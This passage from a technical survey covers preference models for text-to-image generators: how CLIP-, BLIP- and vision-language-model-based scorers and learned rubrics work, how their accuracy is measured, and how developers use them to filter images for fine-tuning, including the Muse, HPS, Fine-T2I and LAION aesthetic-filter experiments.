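Most preference models of 2023 used CLIP, which LAION used to match captions with images. CLIP has one encoder that turns an image into a vector and another that does the same for text. The cosine similarity of the two vectors, a measure of how closely they point in the same direction, indicates how well the text fits the image. Wu and colleagues made HPS v2 by training CLIP further on pairs of images, each labelled [1, 0] or [0, 1] to mark the preferred image. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) gives the loss of HPS v2 as the KL divergence between the label and the predicted probabilities, a measure of how much they differ. For these labels, the divergence equals $-\log P$, where $P$ is the predicted probability for the preferred image, as in the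 Bradley-Terry loss.

Lee and colleagues left CLIP unchanged and trained only a small network on top of it, with two layers of 1,024 units, which takes the image vector and the text vector as input. A developer who stores these vectors can retrain such a network on new labels with very little compute. But the network receives the image and the prompt only after CLIP has reduced each to one vector, which may lose details such as the position of a paw or the number of dogs.

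ImageReward combines the image and the prompt earlier. Xu and colleagues built it on BLIP, whose text encoder can attend to parts of the image while it processes the prompt. A small network then turns the result into a score. With training data from about 1,000 prompts, this version was as accurate as a CLIP version trained on data from 8,000 prompts. Xu and colleagues attribute part of the difference to how BLIP's own training data was cleaned.

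ImageReward was hard to train because it quickly overfitted, memorizing the training pairs and getting worse at judging new ones. Freezing 70% of the transformer layers, so that only the rest could change, gave the best results. Xu and colleagues chose this share, the learning rate and the batch size by testing many combinations on validation data. The training itself needed only four GPUs.

Later developers replaced CLIP and BLIP with vision-language models, large language models that also take images as input. For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues use Qwen2-VL with a small network on top. They argue that CLIP and BLIP capture only the broad meaning of an image or represent it with too few numbers.

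HPSv3 also treats the score as uncertain. Its last layers output a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and the score is a random draw from the normal distribution that these define. The probability that people prefer one image to another is the Bradley-Terry probability averaged over all possible draws:

$$P(x_1 \text{ preferred to } x_2) = \iint \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}} \, \mathcal{N}(r_1 \mid \mu_1, \sigma_1) \, \mathcal{N}(r_2 \mid \mu_2, \sigma_2) \, dr_1 \, dr_2$$

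If the mean scores of two images are 2 points apart and the standard deviations are tiny, the predicted probability that the higher-scoring image is preferred is 88%. With a standard deviation of 2 for each score, it falls to about 73%. The model can therefore be less confident about a confusing image without changing its mean score, and a wrong label then does less damage. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can lower its confidence only by giving both images similar scores, which also implies that they are equally good.

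Ma and colleagues introduced the spread to handle inconsistent annotators. However, they had 9 to 19 people judge most pairs and, apart from choices taken directly from Midjourney users, trained only on pairs with very high agreement. Labels from a single annotator, like those in the HPD v2 training set, would contain more noise for the spread to account for.

UnifiedReward, another preference model built on a vision-language model, generates its judgment as text. A developer has to turn that text into a number before using it to filter training data.

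The preference model that Ban and colleagues trained on Arena votes is much larger and simpler. Its backbone is Qwen3.6-27B, a vision-language model with 27 billion parameters. The input is a fixed instruction, the prompt, the image and an end marker. A single linear layer converts the model's internal state at the marker into one Bradley-Terry score. Ban and colleagues trained on each vote only once, in batches of about 1,000 pairs, so the model could not memorise repeated examples. They also slightly varied the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of every image and added faint noise, so that the score would depend less on such surface properties.

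Ban and colleagues tested how many votes such a model needs by saving copies of it at several points during training and using each one to improve FLUX.2-dev by reinforcement learning. An automatic judge preferred the improved generator to the original in 53.7% of comparisons when the copy had trained on about 10,000 pairs, 60.7% at 100,000, 61.1% at 500,000 and 64.2% with the full set. But at this batch size, the model is updated only about ten times in 10,000 pairs, so a small collection might do better if the developer went through it several times, as Xu and colleagues and Liang and colleagues did with theirs.

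### Learning written rules instead of a score

Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, leave the vision-language model unchanged and learn a list of written rules for it to apply. Their method needs 256 preference pairs and works as follows:

1. Google's Gemini 3 Flash receives each pair with the human choice, explains why people might prefer the winner, and turns the explanation into rules.
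2. Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller vision-language model, checks every image against every rule. The probability that it answers "yes" is the image's score for that rule.
3. A logistic regression finds weights for the rules that best reproduce the human choices. An added penalty on the weights sets those of redundant rules to zero, and the method keeps up to 20 rules with positive weights.
4. Gemini examines 16 pairs that the current rules rank wrongly and proposes new rules to cover what they miss. The cycle runs for ten rounds, and the rules that do best on separate validation pairs win.

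An image's final score is the weighted sum of its rule scores, $\sum_j w_j \, P(\text{yes} \mid \text{rule } j)$. The regression uses the Bradley-Terry formula, so the difference between two images' scores gives the predicted chance that people prefer one to the other. In one list, learned from the HPSv3 data, the rule on realistic and sophisticated lighting has the highest weight, 1.52. If two images differ only in that one fully meets this rule and the other fails it completely, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is 82%. Three rules about including the requested objects have a combined weight of only 0.62, so the chance is 65% if the images differ only on those three. A developer can see from the list that this score would often rank a well-lit image without a requested shoe above a poorly lit image with it, and can change the weights if the shoe matters more.

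Some of the rules are less clear. One is to prefer a coherent, high-resolution image that misses some instructions "over a corrupted or low-resolution image" that attempts them, although the judge sees only one image at a time. The method also depends on more than the 256 pairs, because Kao and colleagues use an existing preference model to choose them and need further pairs for validation. Even so, the whole search takes two to four hours on four GPUs and doesn't require training a large network.

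### The cost of scoring a million images

Learning rules takes few resources, but applying them takes a lot of computation because the judge runs once for each rule. Kao and colleagues estimate the number of arithmetic operations per image for several designs. The table converts their estimates into hours for a million images on one processor that sustains 100 trillion operations per second. The figure for the Arena model is a rough calculation that uses the same formula and assumes inputs of about the same length.

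| Design | Output for each image | Operations per image | Hours per million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based, such as HPS v2 | One score | $1.5 \times 10^{11}$ | 0.4 |
| Fine-tuned vision-language model, such as HPSv3 | One score, with a spread in HPSv3 | $2.4 \times 10^{13}$ | 67 |
| Arena preference model | One score | about $9 \times 10^{13}$ | 250 |
| AutoRubric-T2I | Up to 20 rule scores and their weighted sum | $5.1 \times 10^{14}$ | 1,400 |

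RAHF is much closer to the CLIP-based models than to the others because its encoders are small. The estimate for AutoRubric-T2I assumes that the judge processes the image again for every rule. Keeping the processed image in memory between rules could avoid much of this work.

These differences hardly matter for a few thousand images, but they do for a pool taken from the web. A developer can score everything with a CLIP-based model and use a slower model only on the images that pass. If 5% of a million images pass, applying the 20 rules to them takes about 70 hours instead of 1,400. The faster model must have a low cut-off, because the second stage cannot recover a good image that the first has discarded.

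### One overall score or several

An overall score, like a single rating, doesn't show which fault an image has. With RAHF's separate scores, a developer can select images by plausibility, as in the Muse experiment, to avoid distorted paws, or by alignment to get more shoes. In a separate demonstration, Liang and colleagues used the aesthetic score to steer another generator as it made an image.

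A general preference score is a poor substitute for a specific one. Liang and colleagues compared their own raters' scores with those of PickScore, a CLIP-based model that Kirstain and colleagues trained on the Pick-a-Pic choices. PickScore's correlation with the raters' scores was 0.35 for alignment but only 0.01 for plausibility. This may be partly because the test compared images across different prompts, and a model trained on comparisons need not score different prompts on the same scale. Still, using PickScore with a single cut-off to remove images with deformed hands would have had little success.

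The content checks that Ban and colleagues combined with their preference model produce a separate score. Gemini 3 Pro breaks each prompt into an average of 18 yes-or-no questions, and a vision-language model answers them for the image. The score is the share of "yes" answers. If an object is missing, all questions about its colour or position also count as "no".

A developer who has several scores for each image must decide how to combine them. In a weighted sum, a high score for beauty can make up for a fault such as a missing shoe. Setting a minimum for each score prevents this but leaves fewer images. If 30% of images pass for plausibility and 30% for alignment, and the two are independent, only 9% pass both. Ban and colleagues compared two ways of using detectors for known faults, such as garbled text that nobody requested. Adding a bonus for fault-free images produced a generator that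 an automatic judge preferred to the original in 53% of comparisons. Cancelling any above-average preference score when a detector found a fault raised this to 63%. They tested this in reinforcement learning, but a developer who selects images can apply the same idea by rejecting any image with a detected fault, however high its preference score.

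## Checking that the predicted scores pick out better images

A preference model can fit its training ratings closely and still choose badly among new images, so developers test it on rated images it did not train on. They use several measures, and a model can do well on most of them without selecting images well.

### Four measures

The linear correlation, also called Pearson's, measures how closely the scores $s_i$ and the human ratings $y_i$ follow a straight line:

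$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Pearson's correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Spearman's rank correlation applies the same formula to the images' ranks by predicted score and by human preference, so it ignores differences of scale. Pairwise accuracy is the share of image pairs in which the image that people preferred has the higher score, and random guessing gives 50%. Top-1 recall is how often the highest-scoring image in a group is the one that people ranked first.

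A developer who keeps one image out of eight doesn't use the order of the other seven. Suppose people have ranked eight pictures of the cat. A model that put the best picture first but reversed the order of the rest would get only 7 of the 28 pairs right (25%), but it would still choose the best picture. If the model instead kept the human order but moved the seventh-best picture to the top, it would get 22 pairs right (79%) and choose the second-worst picture.

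Top-1 recall is the same whether the model picks the second-best image or the worst. A more forgiving measure is the average human rating of the chosen images minus the average rating of all the candidates. This difference shows how much selection improves the quality of the training data.

### How well RAHF predicts its raters' scores

Liang and colleagues compared RAHF's scores with the average of three people's ratings on about 1,000 test images. The table gives the results for the version of RAHF that puts the task name before the prompt. The last three columns give linear correlations for a CLIP model fine-tuned on the same ratings, a ResNet-50 image network trained on them, and PickScore as released.

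| Rating | RAHF, linear | RAHF, rank | Fine-tuned CLIP | ResNet-50 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Aesthetics | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Alignment with the prompt | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Overall | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

ResNet-50 comes second for plausibility even though it uses only the image, since flaws such as a deformed hand are visible without the prompt. It ranks last for alignment, where errors such as a missing shoe can be detected only by comparing the image with the prompt. RAHF's advantage over fine-tuned CLIP is also smallest for alignment. Of the words RAHF marks as misrepresented, 61% are marked correctly, but it finds only 34% of the words that the raters marked. Filtering by alignment would therefore let many mismatched images through.

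PickScore largely misses visual faults, and *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that other widely used preference models also tend to miss structural faults.

### What a correlation is worth when choosing from eight

Suppose the quality of a generator's images for one prompt follows a normal distribution. The best of eight random images then lies, on average, 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, which is the most that selection can gain. With an imperfect score, the gain depends on the correlation $\rho$ between score and quality. If $s$ and $q$ are the score and the quality, both in standard deviations from their means, then

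$$q = \rho\, s + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\; e,$$

where $e$ is the part of quality that the score does not capture. The highest of eight scores averages 1.42. Choosing by $s$ has no effect on $e$, which averages zero, so the expected quality of the chosen image is $1.42\rho$.

At RAHF's correlation for plausibility, the gain is 0.99 standard deviations, and an image at that level is better than about 84% of the images the generator makes for the prompt. For alignment, the gain is 0.67 standard deviations, and an image at that level is better than about 75%. Choosing by PickScore would raise plausibility by only 0.01 standard deviations.

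These gains are probably too high, mainly because the correlations come from images with many different prompts. A prompt for a crowd of people usually produces more faults than one for a calm sea. A model can raise its correlation by recognising difficult prompts, but that doesn't help it choose among eight pictures of the same crowd. Suppose half of the variation in quality, and half of the variation in scores, lies between prompts. If the correlation is 0.90 between prompts and 0.48 within them, the correlation over the whole test set is 0.69, the same as RAHF's. Choosing the highest-scoring of eight images would then raise average quality by only 0.68 of the standard deviation within a prompt, or 0.48 of the overall standard deviation.

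The calculation also assumes that the score works equally well at the top of the range. A model that separates terrible images from decent ones, but not decent from excellent, can have a high correlation and still be little help in choosing the best image. Plausibility also has an upper limit, so if three of the eight images have no visible fault, choosing among them does not make the result more plausible. Noise in the ratings, by contrast, makes the calculation underestimate the benefit of selection, because the measured correlation is lower than the correlation with what a large group of people would think.

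### How closely a model can match people

Comparing images made from the same prompt keeps differences between prompts from affecting the result. Xu and colleagues tested ImageReward on 6,399 such comparisons from 466 test prompts. It picked the image people preferred 65.1% of the time, compared with 57.4% for LAION's aesthetic predictor and 54.8% for CLIP. In a separate sample, people agreed with each other on 65% to 71% of pairs, so ImageReward seems to do about as well as a person.

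A model can agree with a random person more often than two random people agree with each other. If, in every pair, 77% of people preferred the same image, two random people would agree on 65% of pairs, because $0.77^2 + 0.23^2 \approx 0.65$. A model that always chose the more popular image would match a random person 77% of the time. But if people were unanimous on 30% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, they would also agree on 65%, and no model could do better than that. So when two people agree on 65% of pairs, the ceiling for a model could be anywhere from 65% to 77%, and when they agree on 71%, it could be anywhere from 71% to 82%.

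In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured 65.7% for HPS v2 and 66.8% for HPSv3, a far larger model trained on many more pairs. These results for later models suggest that the highest achievable score on this test may be fairly low, or that models trained on such comparisons share the same weakness.

A model can predict a stranger's choice of image slightly better than another person can. In Wu and colleagues' Discord data, their model identified the user's choice 43.5% of the time, compared with 42% for other people. The model has learned an average taste from thousands of users, whereas each person guesses based on their own taste.

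To test how well each model picks the best of eight images, Xu and colleagues used another 371 prompts. ImageReward's top-1 recall was 39.6%, compared with 27.2% for CLIP and 30.7% for the aesthetic predictor. The success rate for random choice seems more likely to be 25% than 12.5%, because the ImageReward rankings allow ties and two images may usually share first place. With two winners, a random pick of two images would include a winner 46% of the time, and a random pick of four would include one 79% of the time. CLIP's results were almost the same, at 49% and 78%. ImageReward reached 63% and 91%, so a developer who keeps its top four of eight will seldom lose every image that people liked best.

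Xu and colleagues also had people compare images selected with different scores from groups of 9, 25 or 64. People preferred the images selected with ImageReward in 77% of comparisons with random images and 69% of comparisons with images selected with CLIP. This is strong evidence that ImageReward helps with selection, even though it ranks a third of pairs wrongly.

Ranking whole generators is much easier than choosing between single images. Average ImageReward scores ranked six generators in the same order as people did, since errors on single images largely cancel out when averaged over 1,000 images. A score that ranks generators perfectly may therefore be mediocre at choosing images.

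### Accuracy on current benchmarks

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,000 harder comparisons of images from newer generators, including GPT-image-1 and Imagen 4. Nine general models first judged every pair, and Hu and colleagues discarded pairs when the judgments were almost unanimous. Three people then compared the images in each remaining pair. Hu and colleagues removed pairs with strong disagreement or no clear preference, which left about half. People agree on 95.3% of these pairs, mainly because of this filtering.

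The table shows these results alongside Kao and colleagues' results on the same benchmark and Su and colleagues' results on ImageReward's test set.

| Preference model or judge | ImageReward test set | Multimodal RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 53.0% |
| HPS v2 | 65.7% | 54.6% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 57.4% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 59.4% |
| UnifiedReward | – | 59.8% |
| AutoRubric-T2I with Qwen3-VL-8B | – | 62.5% |
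| AutoRubric-T2I with Gemini 3 Flash | – | 71.4% |
| GPT-5, comparing two images | – | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, comparing two images | – | 74.4% |

The older models are barely better than guessing on the new benchmark, while the best general models get about three quarters of the pairs right. Smaller specialised models are also improving. On this benchmark, the 9-billion-parameter model in *Think Before You Score* (2026) beats GPT-4.1 and every open-source and specialised model it was compared with. However, benchmark labels can be wrong. *RubricRM* (2026) reports mismatched images and incorrect preferences in GenAI-Bench, another common test.

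A model that compares two images accurately may not give useful scores to individual images. Qwen3-VL-8B gets 59.4% of pairs right when it sees both images. When it scores each image alone without learned rules, it gives the preferred image the higher score in only 26.5% of pairs, largely because so many pairs tie. Counting each tie as half right raises this to 58.0%. If several of the eight images tie for the top score, the developer has to choose among them at random. Comparing images directly avoids this but takes at least seven comparisons to find a winner among eight, or 14 if the judge sees each pair in both orders, as Hu and colleagues recommend.

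Hu and colleagues also found that judges agreed with people up to 12% less often when both images came from the same generator. Selection usually compares images from the same generator, so judges' overall accuracy on the benchmark may overstate how well they select images. However, this accuracy correlates strongly with how well judges choose the best of several outputs on other benchmarks.

Su and colleagues tested whether scores reflect the content of an image by showing a model one image with two prompts, only one of them correct. On two tests of spatial relations, the accuracy of ImageReward, PickScore and HPS v2 was close to the 50% expected from guessing. HPSv3 averaged 76.5% over all the tests, compared with 89.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which Su and colleagues take to be the model HPSv3 was built from. Ma and colleagues name the older Qwen2-VL instead, so part of this difference may come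 from the model version. But another model that Su and colleagues fine-tuned on human preferences also became worse at these tests.

They then added pairs with one image and two prompts to the training data. The resulting model reached 66.3% accuracy on ImageReward's test set, slightly less than HPSv3. But when it chose the best of 50 SD-Turbo images for prompts about objects, positions and numbers, its choices were correct 64.5% of the time, against 62.4% for the next-best score. For such prompts, a developer should test directly whether the chosen images show what the prompt describes, because selecting a model by general preference accuracy would have led to the wrong choice here.

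### Images from newer generators

Most of RAHF's training images came from versions of Stable Diffusion. A newer generator may produce faults that don't appear in those images, or follow long prompts of a kind they don't cover. Its images may also be more alike in quality, which makes it harder to pick the better ones even if the model's errors stay the same size. For example, if the correlation is 0.69 on the old images and the spread in quality halves, the correlation drops to 0.43.

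Early evidence that preference models transfer to other generators was encouraging. Wu and colleagues had people compare 398 pairs of images, one from DALL·E and one from Stable Diffusion. Their model, trained only on Stable Diffusion images, agreed with people on 61.5% of the pairs, and people agreed with each other on 63.5%. Liang and colleagues found that selection with RAHF also improved Muse, which works differently from Stable Diffusion. But both tests used generators from about the same period as the training images, and Liang and colleagues call for ratings of images from other generators.

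Results on newer images are worse. HPSv3 gets 74.0% of pairs right on its own test set but 59.4% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, which uses newer generators. The drop could also come from the benchmark's harder prompts and its exclusion of easy pairs.

Du, Ku and colleagues (2026), in *VIEScore2*, compared where models and people marked faults. The overlap (shared area divided by combined area) was 0.29 for RAHF on its own test data and 0.07 on the newer images of SDG-30K. Part of the drop must come from how people marked the faults, with disks in one collection and boxes in the other. Even the model trained on SDG-30K reaches only 0.14 on its images.

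Du and colleagues also trained their own evaluator on several collections. On one of these, RichHF-18K, its rank correlation with people's ratings is 0.69, compared with 0.47 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On 50 text-to-image examples from ImagenWorld, another of its training collections, the evaluator scores 0.59 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 0.62. Fifty images are too few to show which is better, but a large lead on one collection need not carry over to another.

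### A small check with fresh ratings

A developer can find out whether a score works for a particular generator without collecting another large dataset:

1. Take about 200 new prompts of the kind that the generator will receive, and make eight images for each.
2. For each prompt, show people the highest-scoring image beside a random one of the other seven, in random order and without the scores. Ask about the quality that the score should select for, such as plausibility.
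3. Count how often people prefer the highest-scoring image. With 200 prompts, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so a result below 57% could be chance.
4. For about 50 of the prompts, have people rate all eight images. Subtract each prompt's average from its scores and ratings, then calculate the correlation. This gives the correlation within prompts that the best-of-eight calculation needs.

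Under the normal distribution assumed earlier, the image with the higher predicted score should win about 82% of the comparisons in step 3 if the scores have a correlation of 0.69 within prompts, and about 72% if the correlation is 0.47. Rater errors will lower both figures. Step 4 takes about 66 hours if three people rate each of the 400 images as slowly as the RichHF-18K raters did, but much less if they give scores without marking faults.

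At least two people should judge each pair so that the developer can measure their agreement on these images. If agreement is low, the eight images may be too similar for any score to help. The developer can also look separately at prompts that involve hands, numbers or positions, because a good average can hide failures on them. If the score does poorly, the developer can add the new ratings to the scoring model's training data, but the next check then needs different prompts.

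## Fine-tuning only on the highest-scoring images

If a preference model picks better images than random selection does, a developer can fine-tune the generator on only the highest-scoring images. The developer has to choose where the images come from, which score to use and what rule to select them by. Two experiments from 2023 differed in all three choices, and in both, people preferred the fine-tuned generator to the original.

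### The Muse experiment

Liang and colleagues first wrote five prompts by hand, then had PaLM 2, a Google language model, write similar ones, with instructions on length and object category. They did not use existing prompt sets because these were small or too simple. For example, TIFA, a benchmark for prompt-following, has only about 4,000 prompts.

This gave them 12,564 prompts. Muse made eight images for each, about 100,000 in all, and RAHF scored them. The image with the highest plausibility score for each prompt went into the fine-tuning set if its score was above 0.8. The set had at most 12,564 images, though Liang and colleagues do not say how many prompts passed. They describe the method as a simplified form of Direct Preference Optimization, which trains on preference pairs, although here the generator trained only on the selected images.

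Both versions of Muse made an image for each of 100 new prompts from TIFA, and six people compared each pair for plausibility without knowing which version had made which image. They rated the fine-tuned version's image better in 51.8% of judgements (21.5% significantly, 30.3% slightly), about the same in 31.3%, and worse in 16.8% (12.7% slightly, 4.2% significantly). Leaving out the ties, the fine-tuned version won about 75% of judgements.

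Chance is unlikely to explain the lead of 35 percentage points. The 600 judgements are not independent, because six people judged each pair. But even if all six had always agreed, leaving only 100 independent observations, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points.

It is less clear what caused the improvement, and whether the images became better in other ways. The raters judged only plausibility. A generator can reduce visual faults by drawing simpler scenes or hiding people's hands, and the raters would judge those images to be better even if the images no longer matched the prompt.

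Liang and colleagues also report no control run on randomly chosen images, so readers can't separate the effect of the scores from the effect of further training. They could have trained another copy of Muse on one random image for each selected prompt, for the same number of steps. Training a generator on its own images can change it even without selection. For example, many generators use guidance, a technique that strengthens the influence of the prompt while they make an image, and training on the resulting images can teach the network to produce that effect without guidance.

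The fixed threshold also selects easy prompts. Suppose the scores for each prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the average is 0.75 for a calm sea and 0.55 for two people shaking hands. The chance that at least one of eight images scores above 0.8 is

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.8 - 0.75}{0.1}\right)^{8} \approx 95\%$$

for the sea, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and about 5% for the handshake. If the developer started with equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, the fine-tuning set would have about 19 seas for every handshake. The generator would then get the least practice on the subjects that it draws worst.

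### Keeping the rejected images under a label

Wu and colleagues selected training images from DiffusionDB, a public database of images that people had made with Stable Diffusion. They scored each image with HPS, their preference model trained on choices from Discord. HPS is 100 times the cosine similarity between the image vector and the text vector. They then grouped the images by prompt and, for each prompt with $n$ images, used softmax to convert the highest score $s_{\max}$ to a probability, $p = e^{s_{\max}} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$. They added the highest-scoring image to the training set if $p > \alpha/n$. A random choice would pick each image with probability $1/n$, so $\alpha$ sets how many times more likely than chance the best image must be. They used $\alpha = 2$, which requires $p$ to be above 0.5 for four images and above 0.2 for ten.

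Suppose four images of the sleeping cat score 21, 20.5, 20 and 19. The best has $p = 0.47$, so the rule drops it. If the best image scored 21.5 and the others stayed the same, $p$ would be 0.60 and the rule would keep it. Because $p$ depends on how far the best score is above the others rather than on how high it is, four images scoring 11.5, 10.5, 10 and 9 would also give 0.60.

If two of four images tie for the highest score, neither can have a $p$ above 0.5, so the rule drops both, however good they are. It also drops every image for a prompt that has only one or two, because $p$ would have to be greater than 1.

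Wu and colleagues also used images that were clearly worse than the others for their prompt. They selected these by applying the same rule with the sign of every score reversed. In the group scoring 21, 20.5, 20 and 19, the last image has a reversed $p$ of 0.58, so the group supplies a rejected image but no preferred one. In total, the rule selected 37,572 preferred and 21,108 rejected images.

Each rejected image kept its prompt, with the words "Weird image." added at the front. The generator thus learned to associate this phrase with the kind of image that people dislike. When making new images, Wu and colleagues used the phrase as a negative prompt, a description of what to avoid. At each step, the network predicts the noise once for the user's prompt $c$ and once for the negative prompt $c_{\text{neg}}$, and then exaggerates the difference:

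$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c_{\text{neg}}) + g\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c_{\text{neg}})\big]$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy image and $g$ is the guidance scale, which was 7.5. Without a negative prompt, $c_{\text{neg}}$ is an empty text. Using the phrase as the negative prompt moves the image away from what the network has learned to associate with the word "weird".

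Wu and colleagues mixed in 200,231 regularisation images, ordinary web images that keep the generator from changing too much. These made up 77% of the training images. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and learns a small correction to some of them. Training took 10,000 steps, with 40 images per step.

Five people then compared images from the original and adapted generators for 100 DiffusionDB prompts, with the same random seed for both. They voted for the image that better matched what the prompt's writer seemed to want. The adapted generator won on 72% of the prompts and the original on 28%. Wu and colleagues describe the winning images as having "more than 3 votes", but the two shares add up to 100%, so they almost certainly include wins by three votes to two. With 100 prompts, the margin of error is about nine percentage points.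 Images improved most where the original had an obvious fault, and those that were already good hardly changed.

This question is broader than the one about plausibility in the Muse test. Wu and colleagues also trained a control on the regularisation images alone for the same number of steps. In their example images, the control still draws unnatural limbs and the adapted generator draws better ones, but they compared the two only through such examples, without a vote. The result also combines training on preferred images with the negative prompt, so it doesn't show how much either would achieve alone. An independent comparison that includes HPS filtering appears later, with the other tests of whether selection works.

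### One threshold or the best image for each prompt

The selection rule affects which prompts the generator learns from. The table applies five rules to invented plausibility scores for four images from each of two prompts.

| Rule | Calm sea: 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84 | Handshake: 0.72, 0.55, 0.50, 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Every image above 0.8 | All four | None |
| Top half of all eight images | All four | None |
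| Best image for each prompt | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Best image, if above 0.8 (Muse) | 0.90 | None |
| Best image, if $p > 2/n$ (HPS) | None | 0.72 |

The HPS rule in the last row depends on the scale of the scores, so they must be multiplied by some factor, here 20. With scores between 0 and 1, the best of four images could reach a $p$ of only 0.475 even if it scored 1 and the others 0, so no image would pass. After multiplication, $p$ is 0.41 for the sea and 0.95 for the handshake.

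A threshold guarantees a minimum predicted quality, but it works better with a predicted rating like RAHF's than with a score from a model trained only on comparisons. Picking the best image for each prompt works with either kind of score and keeps the original mix of prompts, but it accepts an image even when all the images for that prompt are bad. The handshake image that scored 0.72, for example, may still have a deformed finger.

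A developer who wants both a minimum quality and difficult prompts can generate more images for the prompts that have none above the threshold. In the earlier example with normal distributions, the generator would need about three attempts on average to produce a calm sea that scores above 0.8, but about 160 to produce a handshake that does. If that is too many, the developer can set a lower threshold for difficult subjects or take images from a better generator.

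### Images from a stronger generator

*Fine-T2I* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a public fine-tuning set made mainly of images from Z-Image and FLUX.2, two strong open generators. A language model wrote about 45 million prompts, but many were near-duplicates. The researchers removed these and other unsuitable prompts, leaving about 5.2 million. They also had a model rewrite each prompt in more detail, and generated images for both versions.

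For each prompt and image format, they generated one to three images and scored them with Aesthetic Predictor V2.5, which scores an image without using its prompt. They kept the highest-scoring image only if its score was above 5.5. This is the Muse rule with fewer candidates and a different score.

They then needed to find images that looked good but had faults or didn't match their prompts. They considered HPS v2 and HPSv3 too lenient for this, because both often missed small mismatches and common visual faults. Instead, they used a vision-language model that reasons through a list of requirements before answering "True" or "False". It had to reject an image for even one minor discrepancy, such as a wrong number of objects or an extra finger. The aesthetic threshold and this check together removed about 70% of the images and left 6.1 million.

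Such strict checks could easily remove the difficult prompts, since an image of many objects has more ways to fail. Ma and colleagues report that the final mix of categories differed only slightly from the planned mix. But categories such as people and nature are broad, so their shares could stay the same even if the harder prompts within them were removed.

Ma and colleagues tested Fine-T2I by fine-tuning image generators on it and giving them prompts from a public image arena. The fine-tuned LlamaGen had a win rate of 80.7% against its original version for visual quality and 65.3% for alignment with the prompt. Stable Diffusion XL improved too. In another test, people also preferred LlamaGen trained on Fine-T2I to versions trained on two other public datasets. One of these, BLIP3o-60k, gave the lowest training loss but not the best images, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the dataset's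 simple pictures.

LlamaGen could learn much even from the newer generators' average images. Ma and colleagues did not compare Fine-T2I with an unfiltered set from the same generators, so the experiment supports using the whole dataset but cannot separate the benefit of filtering from the benefit of using stronger generators. A generator trained on another generator's images can also pick up that generator's tendencies and faults.

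### The LAION aesthetic filter

LAION's aesthetic predictor, the best-known learned filter for web images, scores an image from its CLIP vector alone. Schuhmann trained the first version on only 5,000 ratings of AI-generated images.

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced how the widely used later version came about. Its training data had three parts:

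- 255,530 photographs from an online photography contest, with an average of 210 votes each
- 146,372 AI-generated images, with an average of 1.2 ratings each
- 26,730 images from LAION-5B, collected to help the predictor judge images containing text, with an average of 1.5 ratings each

The contest votes measure something different from the other ratings, because people judged each photograph against a theme. Photographs on unpleasant themes such as fear tended to get lower marks. The predictor learned from each photograph's average mark but was not given its theme, so it may score a good but frightening picture too low. Schuhmann chose the predictor's design and mix of training data largely by judging the results by his own taste.

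Stable Diffusion added an aesthetic filter partway through training. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion* model card, version 1.1 trained for 431,000 steps on a broader set of images chosen without the filter. Version 1.2 continued for 515,000 steps on images with a predicted aesthetic score above 5, an original size of at least 512 × 512 pixels and an estimated watermark probability below 0.5.

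Small changes in the cut-off greatly change how many images remain. About 1.2 billion LAION images score at least 4.5 and about 600 million score at least 5, but only about 625,000 score at least 6.5. Raising the cut-off from 5 to 6.5 keeps about one image in a thousand. Wu and colleagues took their regularisation images from this smallest set, so those images were also selected using a learned score.

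A stricter cut-off also changes the subjects and styles of the selected images. The 25 most common web domains supply 36% of the images at a cut-off of 4.5 and 52% at 6.5, where sites for independent artists and photographers are more prominent. Raising the cut-off to remove bad photographs also removes most abstract art. When Taylor and colleagues scored 81,444 works from the art site WikiArt, 208 of the 214 pictures by Edouard Cortès, who painted realistic street scenes, reached 6.5, but only one of 762 by Picasso did.

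### Does the filter do better than random selection?

In *Alchemist*, Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2025) include a control trained on randomly chosen images, which the Muse experiment lacks, though they train from scratch rather than fine-tune. They trained a 0.3-billion-parameter generator on all or part of a set of 30 million LAION images, going through the chosen images three times. FID measures how much generated images differ statistically from a reference set, so lower is better. GenEval checks automatically whether images have the right objects, colours, numbers and positions.

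| Training images | FID | GenEval | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 million | 17.48 | 0.275 | 65 hours |
| 15 million chosen by aesthetic score | 17.36 | 0.260 | 35 hours |
| 15 million chosen at random | 19.70 | 0.263 | 35 hours |

The aesthetic score beat random selection on FID and matched the full set in about half the time. It gave no advantage on GenEval, which is unsurprising because the score ignores the caption. Ding and colleagues tried different ways of selecting by each score and reported the best result, which may slightly favour the aesthetic score. The test also did not directly examine fine-tuning a generator that is already good.

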